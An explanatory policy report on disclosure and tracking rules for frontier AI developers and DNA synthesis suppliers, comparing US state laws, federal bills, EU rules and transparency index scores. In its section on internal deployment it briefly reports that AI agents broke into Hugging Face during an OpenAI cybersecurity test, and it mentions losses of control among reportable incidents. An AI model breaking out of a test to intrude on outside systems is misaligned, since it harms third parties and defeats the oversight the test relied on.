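# Transparency and tracking rules for frontier AI and biotechnology developers

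## What do AI and biotechnology companies know that governments do not?

Transparency rules require companies to disclose what they know about the risks of what they build. Tracking rules let a government track who is building it, with what materials, and how far they have got. Early versions of both now apply to frontier artificial intelligence, in which a small number of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and to synthetic biology, in which scientists make DNA or its chemical relative RNA from scratch instead of copying it from a living thing.

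AI and biotechnology companies can learn of a danger in their work well before anyone else. An AI developer may find in its own tests that a new model is good at breaking into computers, before any customer has used it. A company that makes DNA to order may notice that an unknown buyer has asked for part of a virus. Governments learn of these findings only if the company reports them, either by choice or because a rule requires it.

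### How a developer makes a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model near the limit of current capability, and a frontier developer is a company that has trained one or begun to. State laws in the United States define frontier models as those whose training takes more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. They put most duties on "large" developers, whose revenue or spending also exceeds a set threshold.

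AI development starts with training, in which the developer runs an enormous body of text, computer code and images through a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network predicts the next piece of the data, and software compares the prediction with the actual data and adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. Thousands of specialised chips repeat this for weeks or months. Further training then rewards the model for following instructions and finishing tasks. The scale of training is usually measured by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin.

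Outsiders can see only part of this stage. A large data centre is hard to hide, and the firms that sell chips or rent out computing power know roughly what they have supplied. But only the developer knows what it is training on those chips, what data it is using and what the early results are.

Developers start testing a model during training and continue afterward. Staff and hired experts measure how well it does on hard tasks and try to get dangerous help from it, such as a working cyberattack or advice on growing a pathogen. One common measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate. For example, a model with a two-hour horizon at 50% completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Developers often judge the results against a frontier AI framework, their own written plan for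 assessing and limiting catastrophic risk.

The US government can evaluate some frontier models before release, but only by agreement with their developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington research institute, lists five companies that have agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) do this: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and the White House began to consider a compulsory review of the most capable systems. The executive order issued in June set up a voluntary arrangement instead. Five large developers is wide coverage for a voluntary scheme, but companies outside it have no obligations to CAISI.

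The next stage is internal deployment, when a developer uses a model inside the company, often before or without public release. Engineers use the model to write software, run experiments and help build its successor. This stage is the hardest to observe from outside, because no customers can report problems and no independent researchers can test the model. A model can also cause harm without being released. In July 2026, during an OpenAI cybersecurity test, the AI agents being tested broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

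Most people first learn about a model when its developer releases it. The developer offers the model through an app or a paid API, or publishes the weights for anyone to download. It usually also publishes a transparency report, often called a system card, which describes the model's capabilities, intended uses, limits and risk assessments. Outsiders can then run their own tests, but they still cannot see the versions the developer discarded, the tests it left out of the report, or any more capable model its staff are already using.

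Developers' own knowledge is also limited. Testers find what they think to look for, and a company can be sincerely wrong about what its model can do. Disclosure gives others access to what the company knows, so it reveals little about anything the company has not measured.

### From a designed sequence to a laboratory

DNA carries information as a string of four chemical letters, and a synthetic sequence starts out as a text file. *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, a programme page of the US standards institute NIST, calls DNA synthesis fundamental to American biotechnology but also warns of accidental or deliberate harm. Scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002, and *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) dates the first private efforts to prevent misuse from that demonstration.

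Researchers design genetic sequences on a computer. They may copy a sequence from nature, alter it, or use a biological AI model, which is trained mainly on biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, to predict or design biological molecules. In August 2026 the journal *Science* published work from Stanford and the Arc Institute in which AI designed the genomes of 16 functioning viruses that infect bacteria. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes that study alongside an experiment in which OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected the language model GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures over six rounds. The cost of making a benchmark protein fell from $698 to $422 per gram, counting only the reaction components, and people still had to keep the laboratory running. Neither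 result amounts to a weapon, but they suggest that design and testing are becoming more closely linked, in a phase of the work that leaves no trace outside the designer's own computers and laboratory.

Turning a sequence file into a molecule has long usually meant ordering it online from a synthesis company, which sends back a vial. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, regards these companies as the final check before a dangerous molecule exists. That seems right for mail-order DNA, because the supplier is the first party other than the designer to see both the sequence and the buyer. In synthesis screening, the supplier checks the order for any sequence of concern, a stretch of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin, and carries out a know-your-customer check, the duty to establish who a buyer is before supplying a sensitive good or service.

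A benchtop synthesizer lets researchers make DNA or RNA sequences in their own laboratory that they once had to order from a supplier (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*). Unless the machine has built-in controls, they can do this without anyone else seeing the sequence.

In the laboratory, researchers join the pieces, put them into cells or viruses, and grow and test the result. How much governments know about this work depends heavily on who funds it. A federal policy of July 2026 requires institutions that receive federal life-science money to evaluate all their proposed and ongoing life-science research for certain risks, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. A laboratory with no tie to federal funding falls outside that review. Some laboratories escape every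 kind of review. Mondaq's *Biotechnology And National Security* describes an illegal facility discovered in California that held infectious agents and laboratory mice without the required licences or any biosafety oversight. Unlicensed laboratories have tended to be found by accident, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*, so the known cases do not show how many others exist.

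Knowledge is divided among more parties in biotechnology than in frontier AI. A frontier AI developer trains, tests, uses and releases its own model, so one company holds nearly all the information about it. With synthetic DNA, the designer knows the purpose, the supplier knows the sequence and the buyer's name, and the laboratory knows what grew. A government can therefore get most of the important information about frontier AI by placing a disclosure duty on a few developers, but to learn as much about biotechnology it has to collect information from many separate parties.

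### Who receives the information, and what they can track

A company can share information about these risks with the public, a government, or an independent checker, and how much it can safely share depends on who receives it.

Publication lets outside researchers criticise a company's methods and lets others compare its promises with its conduct. But companies can't safely publish everything. The laws that CSIS compares let developers publish a redacted or summarised framework to protect commercial secrets, and a full account of how testers got dangerous help from a model would itself be dangerous.

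A government can receive such details in confidence and act on them if it has staff who understand them. Confidential reporting suits critical safety incidents, which are events that a law requires developers to report, such as theft of model weights or certain losses of control. New York has created the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust for this purpose, and from January 2027 large developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, according to the trade news site The Paypers.

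An independent checker examines confidential material and tells others whether the company's account is accurate. Some proposals give this job to an independent verification organization (IVO), a licensed private body that assesses whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. New York has instead set up a university centre at Binghamton, which will evaluate advanced systems and help the new state office review companies' frameworks.

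The state AI laws rely a good deal on publication. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that under the new American policy on synthetic DNA, reports go mainly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and government testers examine the screening software. This difference is sensible, because a public list of DNA orders would expose customers' unpublished research and might show a malicious reader which sequences to seek.

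A government can decide what to track separately from who receives the reports. It can track the developers themselves. New York now runs a portal where large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027, and a DNA supplier's customer records serve a similar purpose in biology. It can also track physical inputs, meaning chips and computing power for AI, and synthetic DNA and the machines that make it for biology. Or it can try to track the capabilities developers have reached.

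A register of developers, data on their inputs and measurements of their capabilities cannot replace one another. A register lists names and addresses but not the work done there. Inputs are easier to count, but better training methods get more out of the same chips, and the same piece of viral DNA can be used in a vaccine project or an attack. Capabilities are the most closely related to the danger, but they are also the hardest to measure, and the developer usually measures them first.

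### The laws and bills that recur

Congress has passed no law on frontier AI safety, but states have begun to regulate it. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including six state bills, the safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice and a proposal by Anthropic. It found that all nine include duties to adopt a safety framework, publish it in some form, and assess and reduce risks. The frameworks differ on outside checks. California requires a developer only to disclose whether it used a third-party evaluator, while Illinois requires independent audits, which begin in 2028 according to Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie.

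The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act. It grew out of a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026 and then split into separate bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the act would require companies that train frontier models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by IVOs. Trahan's office said it would also preempt the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, meaning that federal law would displace them.

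That part may change. In November, Trahan was reworking the bill so that it would displace only weaker state laws, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027, and sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Democrats will hold majorities in both chambers of the new Congress.

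The recurring measure in biology is NSTM-6, the 2026 National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening ("nucleic acid" covers both DNA and RNA). *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) traces how screening moved from voluntary industry practice into executive and legislative action, with support from both parties and from industry. The Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that NSTM-6 binds people and institutions that take federal life-science money, but not privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. The purchasing deadlines for those it binds had not yet arrived when CITI Program published *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, in November.

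The European entry in the table is based partly on the AI Act's timetable. The duties on general-purpose models applied from August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later. Developers can voluntarily use the Code of Practice to show that they comply.

| Measure | Key date | Status in early December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California (Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) | Signed September 2025 | In force since January 2026 | CSIS; The Paypers |
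| RAISE Act, New York (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) | Signed December 2025 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | CSIS; The Paypers |
| SB 315, Illinois | Approved 2026 | Takes effect at the start of 2027; audits from 2028 | The Paypers; Tam |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Act passed June 2024; Code published July 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models apply; Code voluntary | CSIS; the Act's timetable |
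| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), US Congress | Introduced 23 July 2026 | Not law; revision in progress | Saxena; Lau and colleagues |
| NSTM-6, US synthesis screening policy | Issued 5 November 2026 | Phasing in; full force in October 2027 | Nuclear Threat Initiative |

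## Why require disclosure instead of leaving it to the companies?

Several AI companies published safety policies and test results before any law required it. Supporters of mandatory disclosure therefore have to show both that governments need this information and that companies will not reliably provide it voluntarily.

### What supporters expect disclosure to achieve

The basic argument is that officials cannot make sensible rules without information about what they are regulating. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) make this argument at length in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill on AI safety. They point out that a government needs information about AI models when it buys them, writes rules, and decides where to spend a limited enforcement budget.

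Bommasani and colleagues draw their historical evidence from industries that knew more than they admitted. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but from 1954 the companies paid for public statements that stressed doubt. In 1968, researchers working for the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas, yet the institute played down climate risks in a 1980 booklet. Bommasani and colleagues do not claim that AI companies have the same motives. The tobacco case is weaker than it first appears, because independent researchers had published strong evidence on lung cancer by the 1950s. Officials knew about the danger and still accepted a single mild warning on cigarette packets in 1966, after the companies had lobbied against anything stronger.

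A second argument is that early warning gives governments and other developers time to prepare. OpenAI wrote in an April 2025 system card that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. A month later, Anthropic added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Governments and other developers could read both statements, but such warnings help only if they act on them. Researchers had publicly warned about weak security on computer networks long before 1988, when a graduate student's self-copying program compromised 5–10% of all machines on the internet within a day. Policymakers still mostly responded to individual incidents instead of fixing the underlying design.

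Disclosure can also produce evidence about whether rules should be stricter or lighter. Experts disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are, and Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) presents disclosure as a way to find out whether further regulation is warranted. The company proposed that the largest developers publish a safety framework and a system card, and that the law forbid them to lie about following the framework. This approach should appeal both to people who think the risks are exaggerated and to people who fear them. However, Anthropic has an interest in the proposal, since it already published both documents and would have had little new work to do.

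The Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) adds an argument about power. Its two writers, a policy analyst and a former OpenAI researcher, had disagreed about SB 1047. They agreed that companies could build systems of world-changing capability almost entirely in secret, with only the companies and perhaps a few senior officials aware of them. They consider that incompatible with republican government, and they propose four measures:

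- A developer tells the public when it first sees that a model has reached a major new capability, as its own safety plan defines one. It need not explain how, and a federal body could release the news without naming the company.
- A developer publishes the goals and principles it trains its models to follow.
- A developer publishes its safety cases, meaning its reasons for believing that a model will not cause a catastrophe. It can redact sensitive parts, and no regulator has to approve them.
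- Employees who report violations of the law or extreme risks receive legal protection.

The measure on new capabilities does the most to reduce secrecy because it applies when the developer discovers a capability, not when it releases the model, so it would cover internal deployment. The promise of anonymity seems less useful, since so few companies work at the frontier that competitors could probably guess which one made the announcement.

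Finally, a common duty could protect careful companies from being undercut. Bommasani and colleagues expect a "race to the top" if everyone can compare companies' safety practices and outsiders can verify them. Without a common rule, a company that tests thoroughly and publishes bad results can look more dangerous than one that never tested, and it may also expose itself to lawsuits. Removing that disadvantage would require a duty to test as well as to publish, because a company that only had to publish existing results could avoid bad ones by not looking for them.

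### Which arguments carry over to biotechnology

Officials have at least as much trouble seeing what biotechnology laboratories do as what AI developers do, especially when a laboratory takes no federal money. Early warnings matter in biotechnology too, and can be more specific. A DNA supplier that receives a suspicious order can warn the authorities about a particular buyer before making the molecule, whereas an AI developer's warning usually concerns what any user of a model might do. The supplier's warning helps only if it stays confidential, so the case for reporting to government applies to biotechnology much better than the case for publication does.

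The argument about undercutting probably applies more strongly to DNA suppliers than to AI developers. Screening takes staff time and can delay or lose an order, and a customer who dislikes the questions can go to a supplier that doesn't ask them. Careful suppliers therefore have a commercial reason to want the same rule for everyone, and Hopkins found that the industry has supported a legal requirement to screen.

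The argument about evidence applies in part to biotechnology. Records of how many orders suppliers flagged, and how many of those were harmless, would help officials judge whether screening is worth its cost. But serious attempts at misuse are probably rare, so officials might learn little from even good records about how many attacks screening prevents.

The argument about concentrated power mostly does not apply to synthetic biology, because no small group of companies there has a lead comparable to that of the frontier AI developers. Openness can also increase the danger in biology, because a published method may help many people who could not have worked it out themselves.

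### How much companies disclose by choice

The most detailed measure of voluntary disclosure in AI is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which university researchers have produced since 2023. For the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them on 100 indicators, with one point for each adequate disclosure. The indicators cover the data and computing power used to build a model, the model itself, and its use after release.

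Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six, mostly from public documents. Two researchers scored every indicator separately, agreed 89.4% of the time, and then settled their differences. Each company could respond to its provisional score, and these responses raised the final scores by almost 10 points on average.

| Company | Overall score (out of 100) | Risk indicators met | Mitigation indicators met | Who prepared the report |
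|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 100% | 80% | Company |
| Writer | 72 | 40% | 40% | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 60% | 60% | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | 60% | 80% | Researchers |
| Google | 41 | 20% | 40% | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | 40% | 60% | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | 60% | 80% | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 20% | 20% | Researchers |
| Meta | 31 | 20% | 0% | Company |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0% | 0% | Researchers |
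| Mistral | 18 | 0% | 20% | Researchers |
| Midjourney | 14 | 0% | 0% | Researchers |
| xAI | 14 | 0% | 0% | Researchers |

The average score was about 41. Overall scores are a poor guide to openness about catastrophic risk, because companies also earn points for disclosing things like water use and organisation charts. The risk and mitigation columns are more relevant, though each covers only five indicators. OpenAI and Anthropic score much better in those columns than they do overall, while xAI met none of the indicators in either. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at launch.

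The average in 2024 was 58, but the two figures are not comparable because the researchers kept only 9 of the 100 indicators the same, made others stricter, and added four companies that all scored below the average. The companies' behavior is better evidence of a decline. OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider, which it had done in 2024, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta released its Llama 4 model without a technical report, and Google published the documents for Gemini 2.5 late, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report for the index fell from 74% to 30%.

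The index has two limits as evidence for a legal duty to disclose. Rishi Bommasani, who leads it, was also a lead writer of the California report and helped write the European Code of Practice, so the three are not independent evidence. The index also covers each company's flagship model as of May 2025, before California's law took effect and before Europe could fine companies. It is therefore useful for judging voluntary disclosure but out of date as a description of what companies publish now.

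Voluntary promises have a mixed record too. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described such commitments as a bridge to government action. The companies' promises included securing their model weights. Wan and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that, by the end of 2024, 11 of 16 signatories had published nothing about how they were doing so. In the 2025 index, 8 of the 13 companies disclosed such measures, partly because the researchers had asked. Outside pressure can improve disclosure without a law, but only if companies choose to answer.

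Companies can also weaken their own policies. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its version of a frontier AI framework, around risk reports and safety roadmaps, and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is a good example of the pressure that supporters of a common duty describe, because a company that had promised to stop on its own decided that it could not do so while others continued.

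The federal government has nevertheless kept to voluntary arrangements. The June 2026 executive order asks developers to submit models for review 30 days before release, whereas an earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. The accord is two months old, too recent to judge whether the signatories will keep to it.

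Overall, the evidence suggests that voluntary disclosure falls short, mainly because some companies disclose a good deal about risk and others almost nothing. A voluntary system has the least effect on companies that choose to disclose nothing. Wan and colleagues attribute most of the difference to companies' own choices, since companies in the same market received scores of both 95 and 14.

### Objections and replies

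Companies object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. Google told the index researchers that it would not publish its training compute because competitors could combine the figure with other details to work out its methods. Anthropic called the information proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Bommasani and colleagues reply that companies can safely publish whatever their competitors already know, and can give more sensitive material to the government in confidence.

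IBM's score shows that a company can publish nearly everything and stay in business, but IBM is not a close comparison for a frontier developer, which has far more to protect. IBM put the total cost of the Granite model it described at about $10 million. The Foundation for American Innovation's proposal avoids most of this problem because developers would disclose only whether a model has reached a capability. Even that could help a rival by showing that the capability is achievable.

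Another objection is that attackers or rival states could use what companies disclose. Bommasani and colleagues distinguish general descriptions of a risk, which developers can publish, from details of a specific weakness, which should go first to those who can fix it. They borrow this practice from computer security, where researchers warn a software maker privately and publish after it has released a fix. The practice works well for flaws in AI systems but poorly for biology, because nobody can release a fix for a virus. A dangerous sequence or method may therefore need to stay confidential indefinitely. Confidential reporting to government partly answers the objection, provided that the government can keep the reports secure. If it can't, a foreign intelligence service could steal several companies' most sensitive findings from one place.

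Small companies might struggle with the cost. Anthropic proposes exempting them and has suggested a threshold of around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. Bommasani and colleagues add that companies already produce much of the information for their own use. For the index, companies had four weeks to report on all 100 indicators, with up to two more on request, and one company declined because its team was too busy. That much work is a real burden for a start-up but a minor one for a company that spends billions on training. The drawback of an exemption is that a small company could build something dangerous without having to tell the public anything about it.

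In *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?*, Howell (2024) raises the deeper objection that developers themselves do not understand what they are building. She distinguishes measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. In her view, European and American rules required extensive paperwork about risk and ignored uncertainty. A company could then comply fully with the rules and still miss the danger that mattered.

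The index offers some support for the concern that companies will comply only on paper. Companies' answers grew longer over the years, and almost all of IBM's followed the format of the researchers' sample answers. But longer answers were often more specific, so standard forms have some value. The usual remedy is to add other sources of information. Anthropic's proposed ban on false statements would let employees report a dishonest company under existing whistleblower laws, and Bommasani and colleagues want independent researchers to have legal protection when they test models. Neither measure would eliminate uncertainty, but a rule could at least require developers to state what they did not test and how confident they are in the results.

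Disclosure may also reassure people falsely. Readers can take a list of completed tests as proof of safety, when the testers may have had little time or limited access, or may have been paid by the developer. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want developers to publish those conditions along with the results. Index data suggest this would be a substantial change. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model that has already seen the questions can score well without having the ability being tested.

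People who support disclosure in principle do not always support a particular bill. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 8094), introduced in March 2026, would have the Federal Trade Commission set disclosure rules for the largest models. The industry group TechNet told Bloomberg Government that its members support federal transparency rules. But Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation objects in Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) that the bill would mainly create new grounds for suing AI companies. His organisation had published the four measures less than two years earlier, but the two positions are compatible because information about training data can support a copyright claim, while news of a dangerous capability cannot. Much of the disagreement is about which facts companies should disclose, and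 to whom.

### Why disclosure alone does not make a product safer

Publishing a test result makes a model safer only if someone acts on the result. The developer might fix the fault, customers might go elsewhere, an insurer might raise its price, or a court or regulator might step in. Each of these requires a reader who understands the report and has some power over the company. Bommasani and colleagues accept this. They describe transparency as a means to accountability and say it often needs independent verification too.

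A law that requires a company to publish its safety framework lets everyone see when the company drops a promise, but it does not stop the company from dropping it. California's disclosure law had been in force for almost two months when Anthropic rewrote its framework and dropped its pledge to pause.

Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959, and in 1968 the US government required belts in all new cars, over the industry's opposition. Federal safety officials estimate that seat belts have saved more than 8,900 lives a year over the past four decades. Requiring carmakers to publish their crash statistics instead might have persuaded some buyers to ask for belts, but the mandate covered every new car. Regulators could write it only because they already knew which safeguard worked. There is much less agreement about what the equivalent safeguard would be for frontier AI.

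## Which AI developers and models should be covered?

A disclosure law needs a test that companies can use to determine whether the law covers them, ideally before they start training a model. Lawmakers have mainly used four kinds of test: the amount of computing used to develop the model, the developer's revenue or spending, the model's capabilities, and an official's decision about which models to cover. Most of the laws and bills combine at least two of these.

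### The four tests

California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations, according to Mondaq. The European Union's threshold is a tenth of that. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The Act classes such a model as posing systemic risk and gives its developer extra duties on testing, incidents and security. These laws cover only general-purpose models, so lawmakers who want to cover biological AI models have to set separate compute thresholds for them.

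*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, points out that no research shows models become especially dangerous at 10^26 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, used that figure for some of its duties (Mondaq). California's vetoed SB 1047 then used it to roughly capture the generation of models after GPT-4. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) likewise call training compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability. Compute's main advantage is that developers can estimate it early. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that the AI Act expects developers to know in advance when they will cross its compute threshold, because they have to allocate computing before a large training run.

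Financial tests mostly separate large developers from small ones. Under *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Illinois uses the same figure. California's bill originally set the threshold at $100 million, and a California State Assembly analysis lists the increase among several changes that answered opponents' concerns.

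Other proposals count spending. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold. It applies to an organisation whose spending over the past year reached $100 million, provided that it also put $5 million or more into one model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses compute, revenue and spending together. As introduced in July, it has three tiers, and the upper two count money over the previous 36 months:

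- A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations. This tier has no minimum revenue.
- A large frontier developer also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending.
- A very large frontier developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending.

Formally, the EU's main test is whether a model has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Compute serves as a shortcut. A developer whose model is over the compute threshold can argue that it lacks these capabilities, and the Commission decides. Because the definition is relative, it keeps up with progress without amendment. But a model could stop meeting it because newer models had overtaken it, even if it was just as dangerous as before.

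Ball and Ramakrishnan object that a capability test gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one could bring them under the law. Capabilities are also hardest to measure during training, when some of the risks may first appear. The objection seems strong against using capability as the only test. It is weaker against the European version, because the compute threshold applies whether or not a developer looks for dangerous abilities.

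The fourth test is designation by an official. The European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 operations if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (European Commission, 2024) lists the number of users, scalability and access to tools as examples of the criteria. In the United States, the director of the National Security Agency chooses the models for the voluntary scheme under the June 2026 executive order. Designation can cover models that no formula anticipated, but companies cannot be sure in advance whether their models will be designated, and the official has to know that a model exists.

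### Working out a model's training compute

A common rule for language models puts training compute at about six operations per parameter per token. Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it trains on. Predicting the next token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much computing again, which makes six operations in all:

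training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The word "active" matters because some models use only part of their network on each token. Suppose a model has 5 × 10^11 active parameters and its developer trains it on 3 × 10^13 tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations

A model trained with nine times as much compute as the European threshold would still be 10% below the American one. It would cross the European threshold about a ninth of the way through training. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will.

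The developer then uses another 2 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards the model for finishing tasks. This raises the total to 1.1 × 10^26, above both thresholds. California's law and the FRONTIER Act both count reinforcement learning and later fine-tuning. California's law also covers a company that has begun training and intends to use more than 10^26 operations, so a developer that had planned both stages would be covered from the first day of training.

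Whether a model near the threshold is covered can depend on what counts as training. Developers often restart failed runs from an earlier point, and they use existing models to write training text for new ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether developers should count the computation used for either. If another model had used 1.5 × 10^25 operations to write text for the example model, counting them would put the example model over the American threshold before any reinforcement learning. Two states could answer differently and disagree about whether the same model is covered. Developers far above the threshold would be covered under any method of counting.

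Coverage is harder to decide when a different company does the later training. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, reads California's law as counting the computing used to train the original model. Airbnb, for example, makes extensive use of Qwen, a model family that Alibaba publishes for anyone to download. If Airbnb adapted a large enough Qwen model for customer service, it might technically become a large frontier developer. Airbnb could not easily check whether it had, because Alibaba has not disclosed how much computing it used to train Qwen. But if the original computing did not count, companies could build near-frontier products on downloaded models and offer them with little oversight. Curl suggests counting all the computing but limiting the law to companies with a substantial AI development business.

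Under the EU's guidelines, a company that modifies a model counts as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which is 3 × 10^25 operations for the example model. A second company that did the 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning would therefore not have a provider's duties in Europe, but on Curl's reading it would have made a frontier model in California. The European rule seems better suited to companies that only adapt models.

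### A rich laboratory with almost no revenue

Suppose an independent laboratory earns $2 million a year and has spent $1.5 billion a year on AI development for three years. It has trained the example model, including the reinforcement learning, and so far uses it only internally.

| Test | Is the laboratory covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California: frontier developer | Yes | The model is above 10^26 operations |
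| California and Illinois: large frontier developer | No | Revenue is far below $500 million |
| EU: systemic risk | Yes, once it places the model on the EU market | The model is above 10^25 operations, and revenue is irrelevant |
| FRONTIER Act: frontier developer | Yes | This tier has no minimum revenue |
| FRONTIER Act: large frontier developer | No | It spent $4.5 billion in 36 months but earned only $6 million |
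| Michigan HB 4668 | Yes, if it spent $5 million on one model | Annual spending is far above $100 million |
| Capability alone | Only if someone measures the capability | The laboratory controls access to the model |
| Designation alone | Only if an official acts | The official may not know about the model |

In California, a laboratory that was a frontier developer but not a large one would have to report critical safety incidents. It would have to issue a transparency report only when it made its model available to others. Only large developers must publish a safety framework or send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. A laboratory that keeps its model to itself could therefore avoid the main duty on internal deployment, because without sales it might not count as large.

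The FRONTIER Act leaves a similar gap. The laboratory spends more than four times the minimum for a large developer, but the bill also sets a revenue minimum, which the laboratory does not meet. It would therefore avoid the three requirements that, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, apply to large developers: a published framework, an annual independent audit and registration.

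A revenue test spares small companies the cost of compliance, but a company that can spend $1 billion on AI does not need that protection. Removing the revenue condition from the large tier would bring in such companies but not ordinary start-ups, which the spending condition would still exclude.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for entity-based regulation, in which a law applies to a company because of the company's characteristics and covers its risky activities as a whole. Their sample rule covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The rule has no revenue test, so it would cover the laboratory above.

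Their main reason is that some risks do not come from any single model. A company might fail to protect a secret training method, which a foreign government could steal and use to build a powerful model. An employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a capable model that can act on its own but has no dangerous biological knowledge, and a weaker one that does. Testing each model separately could miss the danger of combining them.

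Under a company-wide rule, lawmakers also don't have to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust their models and connect them to other software, so a law that requires a report for each new model has to specify which changes count. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capability in anything it trains, stores or uses, and report major decisions in between.

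Rules for AI developers can be compared with American financial regulation, where many duties depend on the characteristics of the institution, such as its size. A bank's products change quickly, and a failure in its internal processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. A medicine changes little after manufacture, so regulators can approve each drug separately. Frontier AI seems closer to banking in this respect, since developers keep changing their products after release.

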